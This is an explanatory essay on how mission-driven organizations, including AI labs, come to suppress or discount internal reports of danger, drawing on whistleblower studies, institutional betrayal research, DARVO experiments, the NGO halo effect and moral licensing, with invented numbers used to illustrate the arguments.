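# How mission-driven organizations suppress internal reports and what this means for AI labs

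## What an internal report is and where it can fail

An internal report is a concern about harm, danger or wrongdoing that a member of an organization raises with someone inside it. For example, a nurse might tell a ward manager that two drugs with similar labels share a drawer, or an engineer might email a director about a cracked part. Most reports are routine. Some lead to no action, and after an accident or scandal it can emerge that staff had warned their superiors. This has happened at charities, hospitals and space agencies, although people who work for a cause might seem the most likely to welcome a warning. The problem now extends to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, because some of them also describe their purpose as a public good.

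### The main terms

The legal definition of an internal report is narrower than the everyday one. The European Union's general law on whistleblowers, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), defines internal reporting as passing on information about "breaches" within a company or public body. A breach must either be unlawful or defeat the purpose of European rules in certain fields, such as product safety and transport. *Internal Reporting*, a short guide from Ethical Systems, also includes reports of immoral practices, provided the person speaks in the hope that somebody will change them. The wider definition is more useful for a new technology, because a system can be dangerous before any legislature has written a rule against it.

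Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Newspapers nearly always use the word for disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators or journalists. Researchers often use it for disclosures inside the organization too, because the person who ends up talking to a journalist may well have started with a manager. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) therefore models whistleblowing as a process in which members who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing decide what to do about it, and then the people in authority react.

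An organization may respond to a report by retaliating, or punishing the person who made it. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but managers can also leave the person out of meetings or block a promotion. The European definition of retaliation also covers omissions, so withholding a pay rise can count if the report was the reason. Psychologists who study institutional betrayal, the harm that institutions do to people who depend on them, count an unsupportive response to a report as part of that harm.

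Suppression is anything that stops people from making a report, passing it on, believing it or acting on it, whether or not anyone intends that result. It includes a manager's threat and an overflowing inbox. It does not include a competent check that finds a report mistaken, and many reports are mistaken.

A mission-driven organization is one whose members and leaders see its main purpose as a public good, whatever its legal form. A children's charity qualifies, and a government agency or a company with shareholders can too. The definition depends on what these people believe, not on how much good the organization does.

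### Why insiders matter

People who work for an organization are "often the first to know" about threats to the public interest that arise there, according to the opening recital of the European Union's whistleblower directive. The directive also names the businesses that make and distribute unsafe products as the primary source of evidence about them. Regulators mostly see what a company files, and the public sees a product only once it is on sale.

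The largest body of data on this point concerns fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees' tips thus exposed at least a fifth of the cases. Internal audit, the next most common method, caught little more than a third as many frauds as tips did, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. These figures cover only detected frauds, and fraud leaves a trail in the accounts that a safety hazard may not. They still show that an organization's formal controls miss many frauds.

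*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is a smaller study of 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries and many kinds of wrongdoing. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization at fault, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, typically for about three years where the end date was known. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of finding out, so in many of these cases someone probably reported the wrongdoing before it ended.

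AI is especially hard for outsiders to scrutinize. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that opaque systems and trade secrecy obstruct disclosure, and that this is a reason to turn to whistleblowers. A lab can work on a model for months before releasing it, while few people outside the lab know how it behaves.

It is not obvious who should count as an insider. European law protects employees, contractors' staff, volunteers, trainees, former workers and job applicants. For AI companies, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats the position of contractors as a central, unsettled question for lawmakers.

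### Five steps from noticing to fixing

Early knowledge does no good if it stays where it is. Before a report can end in a repair, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the problem.
2. That person speaks.
3. The people in between pass the message up intact.
4. Someone with the power to act believes it.
5. The organization acts, and the person who reported can see that it has.

An invented case shows how each step can go wrong. Suppose one model of infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a vein, runs slightly fast after a battery change. Several nurses see one odd reading each, and each assumes a setting was wrong, so nobody has yet noticed a problem with the pump. Beri and Baker expect a similar difficulty at AI companies, where an employee may struggle to tell whether a system is high-risk before anyone has released or used it.

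Eventually one nurse sees three such readings in a month and suspects the pump. Speaking up means bothering a busy manager who chose the pumps, so the nurse may say nothing. This silence is the hardest failure to study because it leaves no record. If the nurse does speak up, the manager, who has forty items to fit into a weekly summary, may write that staff would like more training on the pumps. That is a fair reading of the conversation, but it leaves out the danger.

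Suppose instead that the message reaches the head of equipment in full. The manufacturer's test certificates are in order, the nurse is not an engineer, and user error is a common cause of wrong doses, so the head concludes that the nurses are making mistakes. Even a head who believed the nurse might have to wait for next year's budget to act. Or technicians might repair the pumps without telling anyone on the ward. The patients would then be safe, but the nurse would believe that reporting achieves nothing.

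Nobody in this hospital has hidden anything. Cover-ups do happen, but a manager who summarizes a memo badly leaves the head of equipment as uninformed as one who shreds it, and punishing dishonesty would address only the shredding.

The fifth step is easy to mistake for paperwork. In the European directive, "follow-up" means any action to assess whether a report is accurate and, where relevant, to deal with the breach. Closing the procedure counts, so an organization can follow up in the legal sense and change nothing, which is sometimes the right outcome. The directive defines "feedback" separately as telling the person who reported what the organization has done or plans to do, and why.

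Real cases suggest that people worry about the later steps. Doubt that anyone would act on a report was a deterrent in 40% to 83% of Beri and Baker's cases. The range is wide because the sources for many cases were unclear on this point, and the lower figure counts all of those cases as a no. Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. This shift is consistent with Ethical Systems' warning that when organizations punish or discourage internal reports, bad practices tend to get worse until someone feels obliged to go to the press or a government agency.

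The sample is biased, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains famous cases in which the whistleblower was eventually heard, so it leaves out the nurse whose manager fixed the pump the same afternoon and the nurse who kept quiet. In ordinary working life, probably well over half of reports start inside the organization. Only one of the 30 organizations was a not-for-profit, so the study also cannot show whether a mission makes things better or worse.

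### A worked example

Nobody can read the chance of passing each step off data like these, but made-up numbers can show how the steps combine. The ones below are invented and describe no real organization. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that someone notices a problem, 0.5 that this person speaks, 0.6 that the message travels up intact, 0.5 that a decision-maker believes it and 0.7 that action follows. The chance that the problem gets fixed is the product of the five:

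0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0945, or about 9%.

The organization fails to fix nine problems in ten, even though each of the five steps works at least half the time.

| Step (invented chances) | Starting point | More people speak | More people speak and decision-makers believe more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| That person speaks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The message travels up intact | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
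| A decision-maker believes it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Action follows | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Chance of a fix** | **about 9%** | **about 15%** | **about 24%** |

A campaign that raised the share of people who speak from 50% to 80% would be a success by most standards, but it would raise the share of problems fixed to only about 15%. If everyone who noticed a problem spoke, the figure would be only 19%. Raising both speaking and belief to 80% would bring it to about 24%. If all five steps were equally reliable, each would have to work about 98% of the time for the organization to fix nine problems in ten.

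The arithmetic holds only if the steps are independent, meaning that changing the chance at one doesn't change the others. But an employee who expects managers to dismiss a report has little reason to make it, so when the chance of belief falls, the chance of speaking falls too. If belief drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the chance of a fix halves to about 5%. If speaking also falls to 0.25, because staff have seen what happened to the last report, the chance of a fix is about 2%. Retaliation also makes people less likely to speak, since punishing one person teaches others to keep quiet.

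The dependence can also help. When a manager visibly takes one warning seriously, colleagues may bring others, so a single improvement raises two numbers. The effect is less clear when an organization only encourages people to speak up. A campaign may draw out weaker reports along with the good ones, and after several false alarms managers may come to believe a smaller share of reports.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

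Staff who expect nothing to come of a report can leave instead. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can exit, by quitting or taking their business elsewhere, or use voice, by trying to change it from within. Loyal members are slower to leave and so have more reason to speak up. Hirschman also saw that the members who care most about quality may leave first, which removes the people best able to complain. But someone loyal to a cause may stay for the sake of the mission and keep quiet for the same reason.

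### AI labs as mission-driven organizations

Two of the leading AI labs explicitly state a public mission. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", meaning roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. In it, the company says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

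Both also have investors. Each is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pledges to balance its shareholders' interests against a public good. That status carries more legal weight than a slogan. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the words "Don't Be Evil" in Google's 2004 investor prospectus did not bind the company.

A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board and can replace directors at any time. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, so some of the people best placed to report a danger also own part of the business. OpenAI says the arrangement makes its mission and its commercial success "advance together". By June 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion and had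 filed confidential papers for a share listing (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). To protect its mission, it has set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects three of the seven directors outright. It also helps nominate a fourth, but that appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Anthropic says the trustees are independent enough to check that the company is striking the right balance. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the trust can hold the company to its mission only up to a point, because it does not make the everyday decisions.

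An employee's warning usually concerns this kind of everyday decision, such as whether to delay a launch. The people who receive it at either company have to weigh a public purpose against revenue, and the purpose is much harder to measure. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described to Ortutay a Silicon Valley bubble in which people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". She said someone inside it might not even ask the right questions. A report from that person would fail at the first of the five steps.

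## Institutional betrayal research and what it measured

People may fail to ask the right questions about their employer because they have something to lose. In the 1990s, the psychologist Jennifer Freyd proposed that people can fail to notice wrongdoing by someone they depend on because noticing it would endanger a relationship they need. Freyd and several colleagues later extended this idea from families to institutions. Most of the resulting research concerns sexual violence, and a complaint of assault differs in important ways from an engineer's warning about a product.

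### Dependence and betrayal blindness

Freyd's betrayal trauma theory began with abuse in close relationships. An adult cheated by a stranger can avoid that person, but a child with an abusive parent cannot leave and might lose food and care by confronting the parent. According to the theory, the child may cope by staying partly or wholly unaware of the abuse, which Freyd calls betrayal blindness. Betrayal blindness ranges from overlooking signs of a partner's affair to forgetting abuse altogether. The claim about forgetting is disputed (the psychologist Richard McNally published a critique in 2007), but the argument about institutions does not depend on it.

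The theory predicts that harm from a trusted party does more damage than the same harm from a stranger, and that people who depend on the wrongdoer are slower to see it. Both predictions could hold for institutions, since soldiers depend on an army for their safety and employees depend on a company for their pay. Freyd's *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage* applies betrayal blindness to witnesses and perpetrators as well as victims. Witnesses matter here because an employee who reports a hazard has usually seen a danger to other people.

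### The first survey

Smith and Freyd (2013), in *Dangerous Safe Havens*, made the first attempt to measure institutional betrayal. They surveyed students at a large public university in the northwestern United States, who did not know the subject when they signed up, and analysed the answers of the 345 women. Of these, 233 reported at least one unwanted sexual experience, ranging from verbal pressure to physical force. The women then completed the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire, which lists seven ways an institution might have played a part. Each yes adds a point, so scores range from 0 to 7.

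| What the institution did | Share of the 233 women |
|---|---|
| Made such experiences seem like no big deal | 21.5% |
| Made the experience seem more likely | 16.7% |
| Took no proactive steps | 10.7% |
| Made it difficult to report | 9.0% |
| Covered the experience up | 8.6% |
| Responded inadequately | 3.9% |
| Punished the woman in some way | 2.1% |

Of the women, 46% reported at least one form of betrayal, most often by the university or a part of it such as a residence hall. The most common forms concerned the setting where the experience happened. Only nine women described an inadequate response and five described punishment, so the study provides very little evidence about how institutions treat people who report.

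Smith and Freyd also gave the women a 40-item checklist of symptoms, divided into six scales. They then asked whether unwanted experiences went with more symptoms among women who reported more betrayal. For each scale they fitted a model of this form:

symptoms = a + b₁ × experiences + b₂ × betrayal + b₃ × (experiences × betrayal)

The last term expresses the theory, because a positive b₃ means that each further unwanted experience is associated with a larger rise in symptoms when betrayal is higher. On the scale for sexual trauma, b₁ was 0.41 and b₃ was 0.17. Each further experience was therefore associated with 0.41 more symptom points for a woman with an average betrayal score, and 0.58 more for a woman one point above that average.

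The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists R² values of 0.10 to 0.17 beside the symptoms of women who reported betrayal, but these give the share of variation explained by the whole model, which includes the unwanted experiences, rather than by betrayal alone. Betrayal alone did not predict symptoms in any of the six models. The text reports a significant interaction for four scales, but the results table marks only two, sexual trauma and anxiety. Depression and sleep problems showed no interaction. The women answered all the questions in one sitting, so those in more distress may have remembered their institutions more harshly.

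Betrayal blindness, the idea that dependence dulls awareness of betrayal, predicts that women who still belonged to the institution would report less betrayal than women who had left. The averages were nearly the same, at 0.98 and 1.08 forms of betrayal. Women who felt closer to the institution reported slightly more betrayal. Neither result refutes the idea, because respondents cannot report betrayal they have not noticed, but this also makes the idea very hard to test. The theory's claims about harm have much better support.

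### Which institutions are at risk

Smith and Freyd moved from measurement to a general framework in *Institutional Betrayal* (2014). They classified betrayals by whether the institution acted or failed to act, and by whether the event looks isolated or systemic. In one of their cases, a student reported a sexual assault by a University of Notre Dame football player. Campus police took two weeks to interview him, which was a failure to act. The university later refused to show her parents the records, which was an act. A disciplinary hearing found the player not responsible. Smith and Freyd argue that failures to act are harder to recognize because it may be unclear what the institution should have done instead.

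They also describe traits that institutions with frequent or serious abuse allegations tend to share. Such institutions often have strict ideas of what makes a good member, so leaders can dismiss a complainant as someone who never fitted in. Their prestige makes an accusation seem implausible and gives leaders a record of success to point to. They also put reputation or performance ahead of their members' well-being. At Penn State University, for example, leaders suppressed allegations of child abuse for 14 years while protecting the university's reputation.

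Many mission-driven organizations would fit this description, which closely resembles the NGO halo effect, the tendency of charity staff to glorify their cause and colleagues. But Smith and Freyd built their list from institutions already known for abuse. They did not compare these with equally prestigious institutions that handled complaints well, so the list can't show how much any one trait raises the risk. They also warn that the list is incomplete and that an institution without these traits may still be at risk.

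### Harassment at work and institutional courage

Freyd's proposed remedy is institutional courage, a commitment to seek the truth and act morally despite risk and short-term losses. For example, Oregon State University publicly apologized to Brenda Tracy for its response to her report of rape more than a decade earlier, and then hired her as a consultant on sexual assault.

Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd tested the idea on employees in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health* (2023). They recruited full-time workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of the 805 people who gave usable responses, 317 reported sexual harassment at work in the past year, and the analysis covers only this group. These 317 answered a 12-item version of the betrayal questionnaire and a new 18-item questionnaire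 on courage. Nearly 55% reported at least one form of betrayal, and 76% reported at least one form of courage.

The second figure is less encouraging than it looks, because an employer could presumably earn the point for one courage item, "not covering up the experience", without ever hearing of the harassment. The betrayal and courage scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08), so they are not simply opposite ends of one scale. For example, a company might investigate a complaint properly and still sideline the person who made it.

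| Outcome | Correlation with betrayal | Correlation with courage |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Emotional commitment to the organization | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| Intention to leave within a year | 0.31 | −0.24 |
| Trust in management | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Depression symptoms | 0.30 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.23 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Physical symptoms | 0.24 | −0.02 (not significant) |

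These are moderate associations at best. The paper's title also describes courage as a buffer, which means it should weaken the link between betrayal and bad outcomes. Smidt and colleagues found this pattern for job satisfaction, commitment and perceived gender equality, where the interaction between betrayal and courage explained a further 2% to 3% of the variation. They found no buffering for depression or anxiety, and among employees with very high betrayal scores, more courage went with more physical symptoms. The researchers suggest that such employees may see a late show of support as insincere, or that a few unusual respondents produced the result. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that courage protects health. In a later paper on Freyd's publication list, Adams-Clark and colleagues did find that courage weakened the link between betrayal and trauma symptoms in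 survivors of campus sexual assault.

All the answers again come from one survey at one time. Unhappy employees may judge their employer's conduct more harshly, and the design cannot distinguish that effect from harm the employer caused.

### Studies of people who report

Other researchers have repeatedly found the same basic association. *When Institutions Betray* (Pham, Maria-Ernestina and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a review of 37 studies from 2011 to 2022, mostly in the military, universities or healthcare. The 15 that measured mental health consistently linked betrayal on top of a trauma with more distress than the trauma alone. The reviewers found little research on institutional leaders, the people who decide what happens to a report. Sexual assault in education, the field's original focus, was still the most studied area in the Center for Institutional Courage's *Tracking Research*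 (2023), a database of more than 200 works, as of its April 2024 update.

Research on employees who report wrongdoing is thinner and mostly qualitative. Kathy Ahern, in *Institutional Betrayal and Gaslighting* (2018), applied the theory to nurses who report misconduct. Drawing on existing literature rather than new measurements, Ahern argues that the deepest injury comes from emotional manipulation by employers, which resembles abuse by an intimate partner. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* cites a study in which 85% of 27 Dutch whistleblowers had severe or very severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression or sleep problems. That rate is alarming, but the sample is small and may leave out reports that went smoothly, which Beri and Baker's cases also left out.

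*What determines the 'culture of silence'*, a Swedish university survey, provides a useful check on such figures. Of the 469 staff and doctoral students, 81 had reported sexual harassment. The share who had reported was about 17% both among those in good mental health and among those in poor mental health. Reporting itself may therefore do no lasting harm, which would fit Freyd's view that harm depends on the response. But the comparison does not separate good responses from bad ones, so it cannot confirm that view.

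Recent interviews come closer to showing how a bad response to one report suppresses the next. In *Breaking the silence*, a study of workplace mistreatment, one employee knew three colleagues who had reported abusive supervisors through the proper channels. All three received poor ratings, lost promotions and ended up in undesirable posts, while the supervisors kept their jobs. In *Institutional Silence and Informal Coping*, nurses in Riyadh said they heard nothing after violent incidents. One said that being ignored "almost hurt more than the assault itself", and another said reporting was pointless when nothing followed. Silence after one report can discourage the next, even without retaliation.

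In nearly all this work, the person who complains is also the person harmed. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a set of international case studies of child sexual abuse in childcare, is an exception because it covers complaints by witnesses, and most people who report a safety hazard are also witnesses. Female staff raised suspicions about colleagues to protect children, and some faced verbal abuse, demotion and even formal charges.

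### DARVO and the credibility of a complainant

In DARVO ("deny, attack, reverse victim and offender"), a person accused of wrongdoing denies it, attacks the accuser's credibility and then claims to be the real victim. Freyd described the pattern in 1997 as a tactic of sex offenders, but it also occurs in milder disputes. *Associations between defensive victim-blaming responses (DARVO), rape myth acceptance, and sexual harassment* (Harsey, Adams-Clark and Freyd, 2024) describes an earlier survey of 138 students who had confronted someone over a wrong, sometimes one as ordinary as a betrayed secret. Nearly 72% had encountered all three elements, and those who encountered more of them blamed themselves more.

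Harsey and Freyd (2020), in *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, tested experimentally how DARVO affects onlookers. They told 316 students about a violent incident between dating partners and stated plainly who had attacked whom. The students then read the victim's account and a reply from the perpetrator, who either used DARVO or took responsibility and expressed remorse. On a scale from 0 to 3, the victim's believability averaged 2.42 after the remorseful reply and 2.01 after DARVO. Students who read the DARVO reply also thought the victim was more responsible and the perpetrator less abusive.

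DARVO also lowered the perpetrator's believability, from 2.15 to 1.40, a larger drop than the victim's. Because the experiment compared DARVO with a confession, which confirms the victim's story, it can't show whether DARVO works better than a simple denial. *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies*, a later experiment by Harsey and Freyd with 230 students, also found that DARVO made the victim less believable, but it found that the perpetrator became more believable.

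In the 2020 paper's second experiment, 360 students read a DARVO reply to an accusation of sexual assault. Some first read a short explanation of the tactic. Of these, 58% wanted the accused man punished and 5.4% wanted the accuser punished, compared with 44% and 12.6% of the others. A short explanation evidently changes judgments, though not necessarily for the better in every case. Harsey and Freyd acknowledge that nobody knows whether guilty people use DARVO more than innocent ones, and a falsely accused person would also deny the charge, question the accuser and feel wronged.

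Part of the effect extends beyond sexual violence. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments in which 2,941 participants read invented news reports that called one side or the other the victim. The label shifted sympathy even in a report about a police officer who shot an unarmed civilian. The shift was reliable only among readers who later said the victim wording had influenced their judgment.

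Freyd believes that retaliation against whistleblowers often follows the DARVO pattern, but gives no count. Martin (2025), in *Gaslighting whistleblowers*, describes Helen, a government employee who reported suspicious financial irregularities. Her boss called her work substandard, asked about problems at home and eventually told her to see a psychiatrist. Martin adds that only some whistleblowers experience this. In a Retraction Watch interview, *How institutions gaslight whistleblowers* (2018), Ahern says small slights can be so effective because an employer can explain away each one, so when the target finally loses their temper, it looks to colleagues like proof of instability.

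### From harassment complaints to safety reports

A harassment complaint often depends on one person's word against another's, so damaging the complainant's credibility can decide the case. But if an engineer reports that a test gives the wrong answer, a colleague can rerun it, and the engineer's character hardly matters. DARVO should do the most damage when rerunning a test can't settle the question, such as whether a system is safe enough to release. Listeners then have to rely on the reporter's judgment, and a remark that the reporter is anxious or disloyal may sway them.

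Participants in the experiments are also told, or given strong reason to believe, that the accuser is right. When someone raises a technical warning, nobody knows at first whether it is correct. A manager who denies the danger may be right, and may sincerely feel that the report is unfair to a careful team. An organization that taught its staff to treat every denial as DARVO could no longer reject mistaken reports.

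A larger gap is that none of the studies tracked whether information reached someone who could use it. They measured symptoms, job satisfaction and plans to leave. An organization's treatment of an employee does not show whether it acted on the warning, since it can be kind and do nothing, or fix the fault and still drive the employee out. The findings on leaving are the most relevant, because an employee who quits after a bad response takes knowledge of the problem with them.

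The role of dependence carries over best to AI labs. Smidt and colleagues note that employees rely on an employer for income and health insurance as well as for a fair hearing. At an AI lab, pay may include shares whose value a public warning could reduce. Still, an experienced AI engineer can probably find another well-paid job more easily than a soldier can leave an army, so identity and purpose may do more than money to keep engineers at a lab. Someone who joined because the lab seemed the best hope of making AI safe would lose that reason to be there if they concluded that its leaders ignore danger. Betrayal trauma theory predicts that this person will tend to explain away the early signs. No study described here has tested this on engineers, and the 2013 survey gives some reason for doubt.

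The prediction matters because blindness and silence need different remedies. A confidential hotline may help an employee who sees a problem and is afraid to mention it, but it can't help one who hasn't let themselves see it. One approach is to follow the betrayal questionnaire, whose items cover particular events rather than feelings of betrayal. A lab could likewise ask staff whether anyone had shortened a safety test to meet a launch date. An employee could answer truthfully without first deciding that the lab had done wrong.

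## How belief in a good cause leads people to discount complaints

An employee who reports a problem needs someone to believe the report. At a charity, the manager who receives it may have taken the job because of the cause and may think of colleagues as unusually good people. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, who studies organizational ethics at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, argues that this admiration can lead people to excuse misconduct. De Bruin Cardoso calls this the NGO halo effect, after non-governmental organizations, which include most charities.

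The idea grew out of consulting work on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. De Bruin Cardoso recalls in *The NGO Halo effect* that clients typically had safeguarding structures an auditor could check, but these did not always prevent, detect or resolve problems. The explanation in *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* draws on social identity theory, which says that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and cognitive dissonance theory, which says that people find it uncomfortable to hold beliefs that clash. Someone whose self-respect rests on working for a good organization therefore has a motive to play down evidence that it has behaved badly.

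### Three ways to excuse misconduct

Moral justification means putting the mission ahead of everything else, so that the end excuses the means. In interviews with charity workers, the chief example was misrepresenting or falsifying data in reports, usually to donors. The reasoning is that better figures bring in more money, which helps more people. Interviewees also described misconduct that organizations had covered up or failed to follow up properly because they put the mission first. A manager who fears a scandal may think of all the people who would lose help if donations fell, and one employee's complaint may seem minor in comparison.

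Moral superiority means treating the organization's own values as higher than laws or social norms. In the interviews, sometimes the whole organization took this view, and sometimes one person felt morally superior and acted accordingly, especially where accountability was weak. De Bruin Cardoso (2025) gives the example of Women on Waves, which offers abortion services in countries where abortion is illegal. Many people would call that civil disobedience rather than misconduct, so anyone who classifies such cases has to decide whose standards count. An employee who reports a broken rule achieves little if managers think the rule is wrong.

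Moral naivety is the belief that good people need no checks. Interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels", and some organizations had no code of conduct or did not enforce it. Rotterdam School of Management's press release *New research reveals how charities' moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour* describes cases of harassment, bullying and discrimination in which organizations gave the accused colleague another chance and applied their rules weakly or not at all. Moral naivety bears most directly on internal reports because many of them accuse a colleague.

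### What the interviews and surveys can show

De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues described these interviews in *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023), the first empirical study of the halo effect. They spoke to 34 staff and volunteers from NGOs around the world and collected 151 cases of unethical behavior, which they sorted into 17 types. The most common type, corrupt recruitment such as favoritism, came up in 47% of the interviews. The researchers linked 139 cases (92%) to the halo effect, attributing 45% of all cases to moral naivety, 25% to moral superiority and 22% to moral justification.

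The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who proposed the theory also decided which cases fitted it, and the three categories are broad enough to cover most misconduct. Suppose a charity director hires a friend. A coder could attribute this to moral naivety because nobody checked the appointment, but the owner of a car dealership, which has no noble mission, might also hire a friend. In a stricter test, coders who did not know the theory would classify these cases mixed with cases from ordinary businesses. If they traced 80% of the business cases to the same three causes, the 92% would be little evidence for the theory.

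The sample also includes only cases of misconduct. It has no charities whose staff adored the mission and behaved well, so it can't show how often a halo leads to misconduct. And because 34 people supplied all 151 cases, one person's outlook could affect several of them. Interviews are better at showing how people reason when they excuse a colleague, and these make all three patterns believable. The researchers conclude that the halo contributed to misconduct, not that it was the sole or main cause.

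In *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein later developed the first questionnaire for measuring the halo. In two surveys with 804 respondents in total, a stronger halo was associated with more unethical behavior. De Bruin Cardoso calls this a moderate effect in *The Dark Side of the NGO Halo*, but a correlation can't show that the halo caused the behavior. Dissonance could lead the behavior to strengthen the halo instead, if people who have bent the rules glorify the cause to feel better about what they did. Weak management could also cause both, since a charity that relies on inspiring speeches may neglect to train its supervisors. Unethical behavior also covers much more than ignoring a complaint, so even a proven causal link would not show how many internal reports a halo suppresses.

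### Moral licensing

People might also neglect a complaint because they feel they have already done enough good. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for cases where good behavior makes a person feel freer to behave badly afterwards. For example, a charity director who has spent a year feeding refugees might feel entitled to skip a tedious inquiry. Unlike the halo effect, licensing depends on what people have recently done themselves, not on how they see their organization.

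Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made the idea prominent with experiments published in 2001. Participants who had first had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more likely to express discriminatory preferences in an imaginary hiring decision. Many similar studies followed, and *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at d = 0.31, a fairly small difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two groups' average scores.

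The average was probably too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this in two ways and obtained estimates of −0.05 and 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first might be too low and the second too high. Attempts to repeat the 2001 experiments also found smaller effects. The original result was d = 0.87, but a large project across many laboratories found only 0.15, according to *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the experiments with 932 people and found almost no effect in a scenario about ethnicity and an effect in the opposite direction in a scenario about gender.

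Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested the literature more broadly in *Moral Licensing*. They randomly selected studies that could be run online and repeated them with samples two and a half times the original size. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing, but only two (8%) did in the replications, and one of them was only marginally significant. Another 20% showed the opposite effect, moral consistency, in which one good act leads to more good behavior. The remaining 72% showed no reliable effect.

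Moral licensing may still occur when other people are watching. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments and, after correcting for publication bias, found an effect size of about 0.51 when participants were observed and about zero when they were not. This would help explain why so many online replications failed. It would also suggest that people rely on the good opinion they have earned from others rather than on a private tally of their good deeds. The finding could apply to charity directors, whose colleagues know their record well.

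But these experiments measured things like donations, cheating and hiring choices, not responses to complaints. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, a 2016 review, reports that people tend to stay consistent with their past moral behavior when they think abstractly about how their actions connect to their values. Charities encourage this kind of thinking all the time, so they may make consistency more likely. Licensing is therefore a poor explanation for why a charity would ignore complaints, and the halo effect needs its own evidence.

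### How trust lowers belief in a complaint

A manager can discount a true complaint without wanting to excuse anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how. In its simplest form:

odds after the complaint = odds before the complaint × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the complaint would be if the misconduct were real than if it were not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone complains when a team leader bullies staff, and a 5% chance that someone complains when the leader does not, because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. The likelihood ratio is then 50 ÷ 5, or 10.

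Suppose two managers receive this complaint about the same team leader. Before the complaint, one manager, who trusts colleagues deeply, thought the chance of bullying was 2%. The other, who is warier, thought it was 20%. These starting beliefs are called priors. After the complaint, the trusting manager's odds go from 2/98 to 20/98, a probability of about 17%. The wary manager's odds go from 20/80 to 200/80, or about 71%.

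The same result is easier to see by counting. The table shows what each manager would expect among 1,000 team leaders.

| Invented numbers | Trusting manager | Wary manager |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who bully | 20 | 200 |
| Complaints about them (50%) | 10 | 100 |
| Leaders who do not bully | 980 | 800 |
| Complaints about them (5%) | 49 | 40 |
| **Share of complaints that are true** | **10 of 59, or 17%** | **100 of 140, or 71%** |

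Both managers have the same evidence and reason correctly from it. They disagree only because one trusts the staff more. If just 2% of team leaders bully people, the trusting manager is right that most such complaints are mistaken. Trust leads to error only when the manager's prior probability of misconduct is lower than the facts justify. The moral naivety argument is, in effect, that this is common in charities.

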